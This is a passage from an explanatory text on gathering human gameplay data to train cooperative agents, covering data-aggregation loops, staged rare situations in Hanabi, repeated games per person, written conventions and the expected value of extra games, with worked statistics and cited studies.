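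The loop doesn't automatically correct the opposite mistake. If partners really take the dish nine times in ten but did so on only two of five recorded occasions, leaving it is worth 4 under the model. The agent then carries every dish itself, so the new games don't show what partners would have done. Swamy and colleagues' robot car had the same problem. It never merged, so it never learned that the other driver would make room.

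Ross and Bagnell therefore draw half of each new batch from the current policy and half from a separate source that covers good strategies, such as expert demonstrations. Their guarantee no longer depends on how far the learned policy strays from the original data, which was the main weakness of using a single batch. It still depends on whether the second source covers the strategies a better policy would use.

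*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of a similar loop, in which people asked an agent to build towers. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes with an agent trained by behaviour cloning. They used people's feedback on these episodes to train a model of human judgements, which provided the reward for training a new agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the process. Each round produced a better agent, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did on the task.

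The second round also more than doubled the amount of data, so the improvement may not have come from using the newer agent. And the model predicted how people would judge the agent, not how they would act as its partner. A result at this scale is weak evidence of what a designer could achieve with a few dozen games per round.

### Recording rare situations on purpose

Ordinary games are an inefficient way to learn about rare situations. Fukushima and Puphal examined 1,752 of the released two-player Hanabi games and found 229 cases in which a player played an unhinted card right after a hint about a different card. At that rate, 100 more games would add about 13 examples.

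A designer could instead show people positions in which such a play is possible. If each position took five turns, about 1,300 positions would take as many turns as 100 ordinary games, which have about 6,500 in total. These positions would be less natural than real games, because players would have to learn the history of hints before choosing a move and might guess that the position was a test.

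Choosing positions in this way doesn't by itself distort the model's estimates of what people do in them. If people make a certain play 60% of the time in some position, they should do so whether that position makes up 1% or 20% of the recordings. Discarding games after seeing the result does distort these estimates, so the designer should select positions before people act and keep every response.

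Varied situations can be worth more than a large number of games, as Johanson and Bowling found in poker.

### Several games from each person

Repeated games by the same person can reveal differences that an average hides. Suppose half of all partners take an abandoned dish nine times in ten and the other half take it one time in ten. With one observation per person, the data look the same as if everybody took it half the time. A second observation distinguishes the two cases, because people respond the same way both times in 82% of cases if there are two types and in 50% if everybody is alike.

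An agent that can't distinguish the two types does best by carrying every dish, which earns 6 points. An agent that can distinguish them averages 7.5, because it earns 9 by leaving the dish to partners who usually take it and 6 by carrying it for the rest.

But repeated games from the same people give a less precise estimate of the average person than the same number of games from different people. In this example, the standard error of the average is 0.05 with one observation from each of 100 people, and 0.094 with five observations from each of 20 people.

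This also happens in real data. The 425 Hanabi games that Fukushima and Puphal did not select by score came from only 95 pairs. When they allow for repeated pairs, the confidence interval for the average convention gap is 2.5 times as wide as when they treat every game as independent. The 425 games therefore estimate that average about as precisely as 68 games would if each were played by a different pair.

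The released Hanabi games don't identify the players, so nobody can use them to study individuals. Carroll and colleagues suggested fitting separate models to different people and having the agent choose the most likely one during a game. It is unclear how much this would help. Liang and colleagues' generative model can represent different styles of play. With the same human data, the agent trained with it did slightly better than the clone-trained agent in one kitchen and slightly worse in the other.

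### Writing down what actions mean

A recording shows what someone did but not why. A player in a cooking game may put a plate on a counter for a partner or because their own plan changed, and the recording looks the same either way. If the data also included the player's reason, the model could learn which situations are likely to produce the same action again.

Hanabi is an unusually good test of written explanations because its players have published their conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play the game. Each model could run its program with copies of itself and revise it for up to two hours. In one condition, the model also received a description of the community's basic conventions, with worked examples.

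They tested the programs with a bot that follows these conventions and averages 21.1 points when it plays with copies of itself. Claude Fable 5.1's program averaged 14.9 points with the bot when the model wrote it without the description, and 20.3 when the model had the description. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the description raised the average from 7.4 to 18.5. An off-belief agent averaged 5.2 with the bot. The programs written with the description also used the convention in which a hint about one card prompts the partner to play another, which Fukushima and Puphal's clone trained on 1,700 games had lost.

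The description helped less with the bots in Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark, which imitate people who combine many conventions. Scores rose for two language models and fell for two. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural networks by self-play, penalising them for departing from the moves of a program written with the description. The better version averaged 21.8 with the benchmark's bots, against 19.7 for off-belief learning and 11.6 for the same self-play method without the program.

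These results, from November 2026, are not directly comparable with the 2025 table, where the off-belief agent scored 21.0 rather than 19.7. The new results also don't show how much the description contributed to the final network, because every network of this kind used a program written with the description. The language models already knew a lot about the conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points on a recall test. No people took part, so the results show that text can convey conventions to a program, but not how well the program would play with a person.

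Few activities have a published manual like this. For the rest, a designer would have to ask people to explain their moves, and they may not know or remember why they made them.

### Where to spend 100 more games

How much another game is worth depends on how much evidence it adds about an uncertain decision. Suppose again that carrying a dish earns 6 points, leaving it earns 10 if the partner takes it, and partners take it half the time. The designer has five recorded occasions. The finished agent will face this choice ten times a game, and each wrong choice loses 1 point on average.

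Suppose a player leaves a dish beside their partner once in every 20 games between people. An agent could do this on purpose in every game, and a researcher could stage it five times in the time an ordinary game takes.

| Use of 100 further games | Occasions added | Chance of wrongly preferring to leave the dish | Expected loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.8% | 1.9 points |
| Ordinary games between people | 5 | 17.2% | 1.7 points |
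| Games with an agent that leaves one dish | 100 | 1.6% | 0.2 points |
| Staged occasions | 500 | Under 0.001% | Almost nothing |

The ordinary games would mostly add evidence about common decisions, where it is least needed. If a choice with the same payoffs came up 20 times a game, 15 recorded games would already provide 300 observations and reduce the chance of a wrong ranking to about 0.02%.

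Choosing what to test also matters when there are many options. With ten places to leave the dish and five occasions recorded at each, there is an 87% chance that at least one place looks better than carrying the dish. If the agent then plays 100 games, leaving one dish per game and using each place equally often, each place has 15 occasions, and the chance falls only to 81%.

The designer could instead test only the places that look better than carrying, of which there are about two on average. Testing each one 50 times takes 94 games on average. If the designer judges them by these new games alone, the chance that any still looks better than carrying is about 11%. The data-aggregation loop does something similar, because the agent tries whatever looks best under its current model.

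Testing only those places would miss a good one that looked bad in the first recordings. If partners at one place really take the dish nine times in ten, there is an 8% chance that they took it on three or fewer of the five recorded occasions, which would make leaving it there look no better than carrying it. The designer would need to keep some of the 100 games for places that the model ranks at or just below carrying.
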